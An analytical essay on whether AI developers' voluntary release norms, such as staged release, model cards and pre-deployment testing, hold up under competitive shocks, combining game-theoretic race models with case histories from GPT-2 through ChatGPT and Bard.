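# Whether voluntary AI release norms survive sudden competitive shocks

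## The release norms and why a rival's launch strains them

Companies that build artificial intelligence models have mostly decided for themselves when to release them, to whom, and with what accompanying information. By late 2022 they had developed release norms, which are practices that developers follow and expect of each other when releasing a model, though no law requires them. Three norms mattered most. Staged release means making a model available in steps, by size or by group of users, with time between steps to look for harm. Documentation means publishing an account of the model's uses, limits and test results. Pre-deployment testing means that the developer or outsiders check a model for dangerous abilities and failures before its release.

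Nobody could enforce these norms. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) found no standards body that could decide what counted as a responsible release, and no default forum for debating it. Whether a developer followed a norm depended on its own judgement and on what it expected other developers to do, and a rival's launch can quickly change both.

### What the norms cost

Staged release mainly takes time. Between steps, a developer watches for misuse and studies possible harms, and Solaiman says substantial research of this kind takes weeks, months or sometimes years. OpenAI, for instance, spread the release of its language model GPT-2 over nine months in 2019. The developer also has to pay staff and outside partners. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) mentions "extensive negotiation" over the terms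 on which research groups could study the versions still held back. Staging also helps rivals, because a developer that describes a model and publishes a small version shows them how to build the large one before the large one has earned any money.

The usual form of documentation is the model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed it as a record of one to two pages that names the developer and version, sets out intended and out-of-scope uses, describes the evaluation data, and breaks test results down by groups such as age, sex and skin type, singly and in combination. A system card is a longer document of the same kind that also reports safety tests and safeguards for a deployed product. Running the tests takes more work than writing the card, since few data sets at the time suited such breakdowns. For a commercial developer, the greatest burden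 is probably disclosing information. Mitchell and colleagues did not require cards to reveal proprietary training techniques, and they accepted that details of the training data might be impossible to provide. That leeway made the norm easy to adopt, but it also lets a company publish a card that discloses very little and truthfully say that it published one.

Testing is expensive and takes time and skilled people. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all three then at OpenAI, list the expenses in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* as data collection, system testing, research into social effects and sometimes new technical work to make a system reliable. They also count willingness to delay a release, or to abandon a project that fails, as part of responsible development, so the total expense has no fixed limit. Red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try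 to make a model cause harm, requires skilled attackers and then time to fix what they find. Outside testers need access to a model that the developer may not have announced, and some of what they learn would interest a competitor. Testing also has no natural stopping point. More tests could always find more problems, but Solaiman observes that some effects of a system may not appear until people are using it. A manager in a hurry can cut two weeks of testing without breaking any written rule.

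Anthropic's revenue gives some idea of what a week's delay could cost a developer. The company, which makes the Claude models, took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1.3 billion a week, according to a Bloomberg figure cited in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Releasing a model a week late would not lose all of that, because older models go on selling. But revenue had grown 45% in three months, and Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, called that a poor quarter. He attributed it partly to users' dislike of several Claude models and partly to the strength of OpenAI's competing model, Astra. Another ten percentage points of growth would have added more than $1.1 billion to the quarter's revenue.

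### Shocks, outcomes and causes

A competitive shock is a rival's launch or advance that suddenly gives other developers more to lose by waiting. ChatGPT's debut in November 2022 is the best-known example. Ordinary rivalry does not count, because developers plan around it and the norms developed under it. A shock also has a specific date, which makes it easier to distinguish competitive pressure from slower influences such as new laws or changes in the technology.

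After a shock, a norm can meet one of six outcomes.

| Outcome | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Held | Follows the practice on its next releases as before |
| Delayed | Follows it late, for example by publishing a model card weeks after launch |
| Narrowed | Follows it for fewer models, or with fewer tests, less detail or shorter gaps |
| Dropped | Stops, and announces no replacement |
| Openly rewritten | Publishes a new policy that changes what it promises |
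| Became law | Must now do by statute what it used to do by choice |

These do not fall in a fixed order of severity. An open rewrite can weaken a practice more than a quiet delay would, but it at least lets outsiders see the change and object to it. One company may keep a norm in the same month that another drops it, and a single company may keep up its testing while letting its documentation slip. Missing documents are hard to classify because nobody outside the company can tell on launch day whether a card is late or abandoned. Outsiders can tell only once the card is published or has been missing for long enough.

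A norm that weakens after a rival's launch may have weakened for other reasons. Timing alone is poor evidence, because the major developers launch so often that some rival's release precedes almost any change. It is stronger evidence when a company had already announced a plan and changed it within days of a rival's launch. The company's stated reason is more direct evidence, but companies choose their stated reasons carefully. An admission that competition forced a shortcut is usually more credible than a denial, because it embarrasses the company, unless the company wants the public to think it had no choice.

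Comparing a release with the company's earlier practice helps distinguish the effect of a rival's launch from an existing trend. Solaiman's survey of releases between 2018 and 2022 shows developers closing off their more powerful language models after 2019, so a closed release in 2023 might only continue that trend. The most informative comparison is between companies more and less exposed to the shock. If the launch weakened release norms, developers whose products compete directly with the newcomer's should change their practices more than others do. This comparison is difficult because few companies build leading models, and most of them sell to the same customers. Solaiman also names competition, intellectual property and fear of misuse as reasons for withholding the details needed to replicate a model, and outsiders cannot tell which of these motivated a company.

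### A norm as a repeated game

Economists use repeated games to explain how rivals can keep an agreement that no court would enforce. In each period, every player chooses whether to honor the agreement. A player that breaks it gains immediately but loses later, when the others stop cooperating.

Let g be the one-off gain from breaking a norm, such as the customers a developer wins by launching a month early. Let L be its loss in each later period once the norm has collapsed, from accidents, public distrust or harsher regulation that shared caution would have avoided. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight it puts on the next period relative to the present one. The loss starts one period from now and never stops, so its present value is Lδ + Lδ² + Lδ³ and so on, which sums to L·δ/(1−δ). The developer keeps the norm while

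g ≤ L·δ/(1−δ).

If L = 2 and δ = 0.8, the right-hand side is 2 × 0.8/0.2 = 8, so a developer that could gain 5 by breaking the norm keeps it. If a rival's impressive launch then raises the gain from rushing out a reply to 10, the developer breaks the norm, although the harm from the norm's collapse hasn't changed. If g is still 5 but δ falls to 0.6, the limit drops to 2 × 0.6/0.4 = 3, and the developer breaks the norm even though the gain from breaking it hasn't risen.

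The fall in δ can reflect impatience or doubt that there will be a next period worth protecting. A start-up that is running out of money has a low δ, and so does a company convinced that a competitor is about to gain a lead it can't close. Askell and colleagues similarly argue that very rapid technical progress would make AI development more like a game played once, which would weaken the reasons to cooperate. A single launch may both raise g and lower δ. It may also reduce L if developers conclude from it that the norm is finished whatever they do. With L at 1 and δ at 0.8, the limit is 4, so the original gain of 5 is enough to break the norm.

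The idea that tacit agreements break down when the temptation to cheat is high comes from Rotemberg and Saloner (1986), *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*. They studied oligopolies, markets with only a few sellers, in which firms keep prices high without an explicit contract. If N firms split the monopoly profit and each earns Π, a firm that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole market and earns almost NΠ, a gain of almost (N−1)Π. A boom raises Π and therefore raises this gain. The punishment for cheating is the loss of future collusive profits, which depends on the demand firms expect in later periods, and today's boom does not change that. So above a certain level of demand, the firms can no longer sustain the full monopoly price.

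The firms do not necessarily start a price war at that point. In an earlier version of the article, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984), they keep cooperating at a price just low enough to remove the temptation to undercut one another. The price falls sharply only when Rotemberg and Saloner limit the firms to two choices, the monopoly price or the competitive one. Release norms may work similarly. Developers can cut testing time and documentation by any amount, which is the outcome called "narrowed" above, but they can only keep or break an all-or-nothing promise.

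The analogy is imperfect. When a price cartel collapses, customers benefit, but the collapse of a safety practice may hurt them. Rotemberg and Saloner also assume that high demand now doesn't predict later demand, whereas a successful AI launch tends to change the market permanently. The evidence from actual industries is mixed too. *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames*, an empirical study of manufacturing, found little sign of price wars in either booms or recessions. It did find that prices in high-margin industries moved against the business cycle more than prices elsewhere, as the theory predicts. Together, these findings fit a weakening of collusion better than a breakdown.

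### How much caution a race removes

The repeated game treats breaking a norm as a yes-or-no choice, whereas *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety a developer gives up to finish first. In the model, n teams race once to build a transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its system then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own system works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's system works. Enmity, e, ranges from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where it regards losing as no better than disaster. The larger μ is, the more the race depends on capability rather than on cutting safety.

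Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing its own safety level, s, alone. If no team knows any capability, including its own, lowering safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth s·e. The reduction also adds a risk of ε in the 1/n of cases that the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance when s = μ/(en), capped at 1. If every team knows every capability, the leader chooses s = Δ/e, also capped at 1, where Δ is its margin over the second team. At that level, the second team no longer gains by taking further risks to catch up.

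Setting μ at 2 in their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% |

More competitors and more enmity generally raise the risk in this model, though extra teams can lower it when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. Surprisingly, the risk is never higher when teams know no one's capability, including their own, than when they know only their own or everyone's. Which of those last two conditions is riskier depends on how much skill matters (μ) and on the level of enmity (e).

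The formula for the leader's safety nearly describes a competitive shock. With e at 1 and a lead of 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8. If a rival then unveils a system that cuts the lead to 0.3, the leader's safety level falls to 0.3, though the technology is no less dangerous. In this setting, a public launch does harm both by narrowing the gap and by showing everyone how narrow it is. The model covers only a single race with a finish line, and the teams have no reputation or norm to protect.

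### Conditions for cooperation

Askell and colleagues doubt that AI development must have a finish line, and say it may be a perpetual race to stay ahead. They ask when companies in such a race would cooperate, meaning that they maintain an acceptable level of investment in safety. Companies can do this while still competing on products.

Consider one company facing one rival. It receives a if both cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if it defects alone, and d if both defect. If it believes that the rival will cooperate with probability p, then cooperating is rational when

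p·a + (1−p)·b > p·c + (1−p)·d.

Askell and colleagues identify five conditions that each make the inequality easier to satisfy: high trust (a larger p), shared upside (a larger a), low exposure (a smaller loss from being the only one to cooperate, so a higher b), low advantage (a smaller c) and shared downside (a smaller d). With the invented values a = 4, b = 0, c = 3 and d = 2, the company cooperates if it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is above two thirds. If a shock increases the reward for rushing and raises c to 5, the required probability exceeds 1, so no amount of trust is enough.

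Distrust also reinforces itself, because a company that visibly loses confidence in a rival gives the rival grounds to lose confidence in turn. Close competition makes this worse, since the leaders have more to gain from letting each other down. Askell and colleagues therefore recommend that companies be open about their intentions and conduct. This doesn't contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information raises risk, because that finding concerns how capable rivals are rather than how carefully they behave. But a system card usually contains both kinds of information, so a developer reading a competitor's card for reassurance about its testing will also find the benchmark scores.

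All of this assumes that arriving first is valuable. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be, since companies that enter a market later can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some studies find that late entrants often do better. They also argue that drug companies, which have strong reasons to hurry, do not race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and buyers have together made safety failures expensive enough to maintain a minimum standard across the industry.

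*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some support for the link between rivalry and risk-taking. Its main finding is that players who fall behind turn to unsafe choices, and a rival's launch puts other developers in that position. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a follow-up that reuses the game, describes the rules. In each round, two companies choose Safe or Unsafe without knowing the other's choice. Safe advances a company by 1 and Unsafe by 1.5, and Unsafe also earns more points in that round whatever the other company does. However, a private risk builds up and can leave a player with nothing at the end. According to the original study, two players who always choose Safe can expect 59 points each, and two who always choose Unsafe can expect 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster. Both therefore do better by always choosing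 Safe once the maximum risk passes roughly 13%. The experimenters chose the payoffs, though, so the result is evidence of the effect's direction but hardly any evidence of its size among real companies.

### Customers, hidden breaches and absent punishment

Buyers may reward safety, which would reduce g, a developer's gain from breaking a norm. If g falls to zero or below, the developer has no incentive to break the norm, even without a repeated game. *The Role of Cooperation* accepts that customers who can judge a product's safety will pay more for a safer one, but doubts that many can judge a complex AI system. Business customers have a stronger motive to find out how safe a system is. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models companies that build products on a provider's AI model, bear the cost when it causes accidents, and so may pay the provider for extra safety training.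 Documentation also seems to attract users. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of 32,000 model cards, found that cards had a moderate effect on model downloads.

Restraint can also put buyers off. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company warned in its share-offering documents that customers might delay or forgo purchases because of the resulting dispute. The dispute was over uses rather than release, but holding back a release can lose customers too. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* calls safety central to the company's brand but also advises investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow its product releases. Companies can also have goals besides revenue.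 According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its legal form obliges it to balance stockholders' financial interests against those of the people it affects and a stated public purpose. Askell and colleagues treat companies as pure profit-seekers only in order to examine a bad case, and they warn that the assumption can be self-fulfilling.

The second difficulty is that a breach may go unseen. In Rotemberg and Saloner's market, every firm's choice becomes common knowledge at the end of each period. With AI releases, anyone can notice that a model card is missing, but only insiders may know that a company tested for one week instead of four. Suppose rivals detect a breach with probability q and an undetected breach carries no penalty. The limit on g becomes q·L·δ/(1−δ). With L = 2, δ = 0.8 and an even chance of detection, the limit is 4 instead of 8, so a gain of 5 breaks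 the norm even without a shock. On this reasoning, testing should erode sooner than documentation, and much of the erosion should not appear in the public record. Vague commitments make detection harder still, because a company can spend a little less on safety each year without ever clearly breaking its commitment.

Finally, the loss L exists only if somebody imposes it. A firm whose rival undercuts a cartel price has a good commercial reason to cut its own. A developer whose rival skips a safety test could retaliate by skipping its own, but this would harm the public and the developer itself as much as the offender, and a cautious company may well refuse. If everyone else carries on as before, the offender loses nothing, the right-hand side of the condition is zero, and any gain is enough to make breaking the norm worthwhile. Companies acting alone may be unable to avoid a race. *Cooperating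 against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses two profit-maximising firms that can each speed up or slow down at any moment while safety advances at a fixed pace. Under certain conditions on risk and discounting, the only outcome consistent with threats that the firms would actually carry out is that both race permanently.

Outside enforcement changes companies' incentives to comply. Askell and colleagues contrast two American schemes of industry self-regulation: Responsible Care, in chemicals, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants and which observers generally rate as more successful. One likely reason is that the nuclear body works under an arrangement with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency that can oversee the programme and impose real sanctions, while Responsible Care had no such backing.

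## How the norms formed from GPT-2 to DALL·E 2

Staged release began as one company's experiment. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. AI researchers usually put their code and trained model online with the paper. OpenAI published a paper and the smallest of GPT-2's four versions, but withheld the larger versions, the training code and the data. It explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people could use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, post fake or abusive content on social media, and automate spam and phishing. OpenAI wasn't sure it was right, and it knew that some researchers could reproduce the model anyway. It hoped to limit how many did so and to give the field time to discuss the problem.

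According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI changed its position in May from withholding the full GPT-2 model to what it called a staged release. It released smaller versions first because larger ones generally wrote more coherent text. Size was measured in parameters, the values that a model adjusts during training. OpenAI released the version with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November.

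OpenAI had motives besides fear of misuse. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, which draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers, quotes a senior OpenAI employee who also wanted to set a precedent. The employee reasoned that publication habits would take years to change, so somebody should start while the danger still looked like a joke. Competition mattered too. In January 2019, Google researchers had described a related model design and mentioned realistic long articles as a possible application. OpenAI's staff expected Google to publish in the normal way and wanted to frame the discussion first. A rival's progress therefore helped start this norm, because OpenAI could slow the spread of an ability only while others lacked it.

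### What OpenAI learned between stages

OpenAI let four institutions study the versions of GPT-2 that the public could not yet download. Cornell University tested whether readers believed the model's writing, and a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies tried to produce propaganda with it. The University of Oregon worked on measuring its biases, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting its output statistically.

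The Cornell work affected the release most directly. In August OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers had found GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*, and this made the company more cautious. By November the Cornell researchers had compared the versions on a ten-point credibility scale. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI cited the small increase between the last two as a reason to release the full model, evidence it would not have had if it had released every version in February.

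The Middlebury researchers trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and got consistent propaganda for white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. OpenAI released the full model even though its own detector recognised the model's text only about 95% of the time. The company had said in August that a detector in real use would probably need 99.9% accuracy or better. If machines wrote 100 of 10,000 posts and a detector misclassified 5% of each kind, it would catch 95 of the machine-written posts but also flag 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so about five in six flagged posts would have been written by people.

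Solaiman and colleagues also looked for actual misuse by monitoring forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. They found people discussing misuse, most of whom understood little about machine learning, but no sign that anyone was building a tool, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. They acknowledged that governments and skilled criminals would be much harder to observe. The lack of visible misuse is also weak evidence about the largest version, because the public could download only the smaller ones for most of this period.

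### Copies of GPT-2

Holding back GPT-2 would achieve little if somebody else released an equivalent. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated it. Several developers announced copies or similar models that year and made different choices about release.

| Model and developer | Announced | What the developer released |
|---|---|---|
| Grover, University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI | May | Training code and smaller versions; the largest version in September |
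| Replica by Connor Leahy, a student in Germany | June | Code, but no trained model |
| HAIM, AI21 Labs | August | A version with 345 million parameters |
| Megatron (8.3 billion parameters), NVIDIA | August | Training code, but no trained model |
| OpenGPT-2 (1.5 billion), Brown University | August | The full model |
| CTRL (1.6 billion), Salesforce | September | The full model |

Developers could follow OpenAI's example without sharing its fears. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, thought OpenAI was overstating the risk of fake news but held back its larger model out of respect for colleagues. Hugging Face, which was then building a chatbot, also kept to the sizes that OpenAI had released. One of its staff told Shevlane that going further would have been unfair because the company had borrowed so much from GPT-2. NVIDIA wanted to avoid bad publicity, according to the OpenAI employee.

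Leahy came close to breaking the norm. He announced his replica on 6 June 2019 and said he would publish it unless someone changed his mind. OpenAI staff called him to explain how people might misuse the model, but he still leaned towards publishing. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with advanced AI, then told him that GPT-2 was fairly harmless, but that one day a developer would need extra time to make a dangerous system safe, and the field should already be used to granting it. Leahy agreed and withheld the model. By then he had also learned that his replica was poor. Leahy's *Addendum* (2019) gives its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, as 109 on one standard test, compared with less than 9 for GPT-2. He doubted that it wrote even as well as the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI had already released, so withholding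 it did more to preserve the norm than to keep the public safe.

Two master's students at Brown University chose instead to release their copy of GPT-2. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues argue that if two people with no experience in language modelling could copy GPT-2, very many others could too, and that defenders needed large models to detect machine-written text. They estimate that training cost about $50,000 in cloud computing.

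The Brown students did not pay for their computing. Google gave it free to them and to Leahy, and the Grover and CTRL teams also trained on Google's machines. One of the students told Shevlane that Google hoped for more papers using models that, for a while, were much easier to train on its chips. NVIDIA's Megatron code then made it easier to train such models on NVIDIA's chips. So the commercial rivalry that put the most pressure on GPT-2's staged release was between sellers of computing, who stood to gain when others trained large models.

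OpenAI completed its release schedule. Although others had released larger models since August, the company wrote in November that it had kept to its original plan to give the field a complete test case. The employee Shevlane interviewed conceded that the prevalence of similar models had contributed to the decision to release the last version. Both accounts can be true, because further delay would have protected very little once a full-size copy was online. By the standard set out earlier, the norm held at OpenAI. Shevlane calls the episode a partial success, in that a malicious person had to wait about four to seven months to download something similar to the largest GPT-2.

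### The case against withholding GPT-2

Many researchers disliked the exercise. Clark (2024), in *Import AI 375*, recalls complaints from his time running OpenAI's policy team that the company was marketing a trinket, that it had betrayed academic norms and the "open" in its name, and that its staff were naive young people making claims about a world they did not understand. Shevlane's account helps explain why the charge of publicity-seeking was hard to answer. A laboratory that calls its model newly dangerous is also claiming to have built something new, and university researchers already thought companies took too much credit.

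The stronger objection was that secrecy obstructed research. *How to Share Dangerous AI* notes that outsiders could not replicate the results from what OpenAI had published, although the Brown students then came close. Rowan Zellers, who led the work on Grover, told Shevlane that the biggest danger was withholding such models, because researchers would then have no defence ready when malicious people built better ones. His team gave its largest model to researchers who emailed to ask for it, and he vetted them only by looking up their names online.

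OpenAI had four partners, published a template agreement for sharing models, and released roughly 250,000 output samples from each version that anyone could use to study detection. But the company alone decided who could examine the large models. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral board to choose who gets early access during a staged release. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing access over an unflattering finding.

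Clark later accepted part of the criticism. He wrote that the misuses OpenAI had predicted did happen, but mostly years later and with much better systems, and that OpenAI had run too few experiments to justify its warnings. He also suspected that an ordinary release would have led to fewer copies, because fewer people would have wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. His suspicion fits Leahy, who told Shevlane that the mystery had made copying GPT-2 more attractive, and it partly fits the Brown students. It fits NVIDIA and Google less well, since they had hardware to promote.

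Clark also estimated that by 2024 a model like GPT-2 cost about $250 to train, so nobody could have contained it for long. Defenders of staged release could reply that they had only hoped to gain time, and that the habit of staging releases mattered more than GPT-2 itself.

### From model cards to system cards

OpenAI also published a model card for GPT-2, based on the proposal by Mitchell and colleagues. Their format has nine sections, and they illustrated it with a card for a program that detects smiles in photographs.

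| Section | What they wrote for the smile detector |
|---|---|
| Model details | Researchers at Google and the University of Toronto built it in 2018; version 1; a neural network first trained to recognise faces |
| Intended use | Adding cartoon smiles, describing photos to blind people, finding smiling pictures; unsuitable for judging emotions |
| Factors | Results by age group and gender; race, skin type, camera and lighting may also matter |
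| Metrics | Four error rates, with 95% confidence intervals |
| Evaluation data | The test portion of CelebA, a public set of celebrity photos |
| Training data | The training portion of CelebA |
| Quantitative analyses | Charts of each error rate by age, gender and both together |
| Ethical considerations | The faces belong to public figures, and the researchers inferred nothing new about them |
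| Caveats and recommendations | No data on race or skin type, and only two gender categories; better test data would record skin type, camera and lighting |

The charts are the most useful part. When the program labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups. It also missed more real smiles among men as a whole. A single accuracy figure would have hidden both problems. Mitchell and colleagues knew that a card's value depends on the honesty of whoever writes it, and they did not expect any standard format to prevent misleading cards soon. They therefore recommended using cards together with outside audits and adversarial testing.

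A card of this kind suits a program with one job. GPT-2 had no fixed task, so its developers had to choose what to look for. They probed it for bias and found, for example, that it associated the word "criminal" with men. With later models, the potential for harm also depended on filters, usage rules and who had access, which are all outside the model itself. When OpenAI announced its image generator DALL·E 2 in April 2022, it published an early system card that covered those safeguards and the results of red-teaming as well as the model.

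### Access through a gate

In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, its next and much larger language model, through a private interface rather than repeating the GPT-2 procedure. Approved users sent text to OpenAI's computers and received the model's continuation, while the parameters stayed with the company. This let OpenAI monitor how people used it, change its filters and cut off abusers, whereas nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded. Copying was also less of a threat, because GPT-3 cost at least ten times as much to train as GPT-2, according to Shevlane.

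With the interface, OpenAI could release GPT-3 in stages by admitting more users instead of releasing larger models, and in November 2021 it ended the waiting list. *Staged release*, a later post on the term, says its meaning has become vaguer since GPT-2. The interface also let OpenAI charge for GPT-3, which would have been hard if it had given the model away. Caution and commercial interest favoured the same choice, so GPT-3's release is poor evidence of how much revenue OpenAI would have given up for safety.

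Other companies also withheld models. In January 2020 Google researchers described a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters but didn't release it, citing unsolved problems of safety and bias. Google later did the same with LaMDA, a more advanced conversational model, and in May 2022 with Imagen, an image generator. Microsoft withheld a language model with 17 billion parameters. Facebook withheld a poker program, reportedly because players could have used it to cheat online. Shevlane thinks corporate hierarchy helped, since a company can stop its researchers from publishing, which a university department usually can't do.

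The release of DALL·E 2 combined several of these practices. OpenAI put applicants on a waiting list and invited outside experts to try to make the system produce harmful images. The company had removed many violent and sexual pictures from the training data, and it told early users not to share realistic images of faces. It could loosen each restriction separately as it learned more.

Developers also tried to write the norms down. OpenAI had worked since 2019 with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and civil-society groups. In 2021, the Partnership recommended that researchers discuss possible harms in their papers and that managers and conferences review those harms earlier. It left the decision to publish with the developer. Salesforce's earlier release of CTRL had suggested that such advice might change little. Its researchers consulted the Partnership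 beforehand, then released the full model without contacting OpenAI's policy team.

In June 2022 Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs, three companies that sold access to language models, published joint practices for deploying them. The companies recommended that developers publish and enforce rules of use, reduce and document harmful behaviour, and share what they learned. Competitors had not publicly agreed on such practices before, but the practices set no minimum testing period and created no way to check compliance.

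### Open release on principle

Some developers objected to gated access because it let a few companies decide who could study powerful models. Leahy, who had withheld his copy of GPT-2 in 2019, later co-founded EleutherAI, an open-source research group known for the GPT-Neo language models, as Longterm Wiki's *Connor Leahy* records. EleutherAI published its models' parameters so that outsiders, including safety researchers, could inspect and modify them. Anyone can download and run such open-weight models, and their developers cannot withdraw them.

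Hugging Face, which had matched OpenAI's caution in 2019, also changed course. It coordinated the large international collaboration that released BLOOM, an open-weight model about as large as GPT-3, in July 2022. The collaborators published a detailed model card and a licence that prohibited certain harmful uses. They accepted the norm of documenting models but rejected withholding them, so a developer's view of one norm did not predict its view of the others.

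By mid-2022, some norms had more followers than others. Of the developers described here, only OpenAI and the Grover team had released a language model in stages, from a small version to the largest. At least four big companies, Google, Microsoft, Facebook and NVIDIA, had held back a model. Three developers had signed the joint practices. Documentation probably had the most followers, partly because it took little effort. According to *What's documented in AI?*, Hugging Face even offers a web tool for writing model cards. Outside red-teaming before a launch was much rarer, and DALL·E 2 was the most prominent example.

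Competition had hardly tested these norms. OpenAI had no customers to lose while it held back GPT-2, and Google was not selling LaMDA or Imagen. The gain from breaking a norm, g in the repeated game, was therefore small. Even so, two students with free computing put a full-size copy of GPT-2 online just over six months after OpenAI announced the model. DALL·E 2 still had a waiting list in July 2022, a month before the release of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download.

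## Stable Diffusion, ChatGPT and the launches of early 2023

The start-up Stability AI released its image generator Stable Diffusion in two steps in the summer of 2022. Its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* offered the trained parameters to researchers and promised a public release soon. On 22 August the company put the parameters and code online under a licence that let people run the model on most recent home computers, as Open Future's *Stable Diffusion text to image generator released under an open license* (2022) reported. The researchers-only step lasted weeks, whereas OpenAI had spread GPT-2's release over nine months.

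Stability AI nominally kept several of the norms. Its *Stable Diffusion Public Release* links to a model card, makes users responsible for ethical and lawful use, and describes a safety classifier that removes unwanted images by default. But users could readily adjust the classifier, and because they ran the model on their own machines, Stability AI couldn't monitor what they made or cut off their access.

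Just over five weeks later, on 28 September, OpenAI ended the waiting list for DALL·E 2.

### Why DALL·E 2's waiting list ended

OpenAI gave a safety reason for removing DALL·E's waitlist. Its *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) says months of real use had made its filters better at rejecting violent and sexual requests, and mentions new techniques for detecting misuse. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI removes waitlist for DALL-E 2, its powerful text-to-image AI generator* (2022) reported the same explanation that day.

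Reporters noticed the competition. VentureBeat's coverage of the announcement also mentioned the launches of Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, another image generator, which had opened to the public in mid-July. *OpenAI’s image generator DALL-E is available for anyone to use immediately*, in The Verge, said that both were much easier to access and had drawn attention away from DALL·E 2. Stable Diffusion was also free, while OpenAI had begun to charge for DALL·E 2.

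But OpenAI had started widening access before August. It let in 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users in March 2022, then 1,000 people a week from April. On 20 July, in *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022), OpenAI promised to invite a million people from the waiting list over the coming weeks. At 1,000 a week that would have taken 19 years, so the main acceleration came a month before Stable Diffusion's release. By the time OpenAI ended the waiting list, 1.5 million people were already using DALL·E 2.

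OpenAI's July expansion of access to DALL-E 2 came only a few days after Midjourney opened, which is suspicious, but OpenAI introduced prices and credits at the same time and is unlikely to have arranged all of that in a week. It had also ended GPT-3's waiting list in 2021, before any comparable rush to release. Competition may well have brought the September date forward, but there is little sign that it changed the plan. OpenAI kept its content filters and was still testing outside developers' access with only a few customers. Wiggers (2022), in *OpenAI removes the waitlist for DALL-E 2, allowing anyone to sign up*, interpreted OpenAI's slow schedule as an attempt to avoid the controversy around Stable Diffusion.

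Stable Diffusion weakened the effect of OpenAI's restrictions more than the restrictions themselves. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at Berkeley, told KQED that his group had the model running within an hour, and that OpenAI's careful safeguards "in some ways don't matter anymore". Casper, Christoffersen and Yew, in *OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat*, warned that people could now make sexual images of specific individuals for blackmail or harassment with almost no effort. They partly blame OpenAI's decision to publish its work in April. "Copycat" may be unfair, since two of Stable Diffusion's main developers were building on their own earlier research, but OpenAI had shown how large the audience was.

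Stability AI suffered no serious penalty for releasing Stable Diffusion. US Representative Anna Eshoo wrote to White House officials that companies releasing unsafe models should not benefit from their carelessness, but Stability AI later announced $101 million in funding.

Google, meanwhile, refused to release its two image generators, Imagen and Parti, or even to demonstrate them publicly, citing bias, harassment and misinformation, according to the Washington Post's *AI-generated images, like DALL-E, spark rival brands and controversy*. Farid could not get access to them for forensic research. Google's conduct three months later is much more informative because it was this cautious in September 2022.

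### From ChatGPT to Bard

OpenAI opened ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could use free of charge, on 30 November 2022. The main events around it ran as follows.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2022 | OpenAI finishes training GPT-4 and starts recruiting outside testers |
| November 2022 | Microsoft tests a Bing chatbot on users in India |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI opens ChatGPT |
| December 2022 | Google's leaders declare a "code red" |
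| February 2023 | Google announces its chatbot, Bard |
| 7 February 2023 | Microsoft unveils a Bing search engine with chat |
| Mid-February 2023 | Bing's strange replies make front-page news, and Microsoft shortens its conversations |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| March 2023 | Google opens Bard; Anthropic releases Claude |
| May 2023 | Microsoft and Google end their waiting lists |

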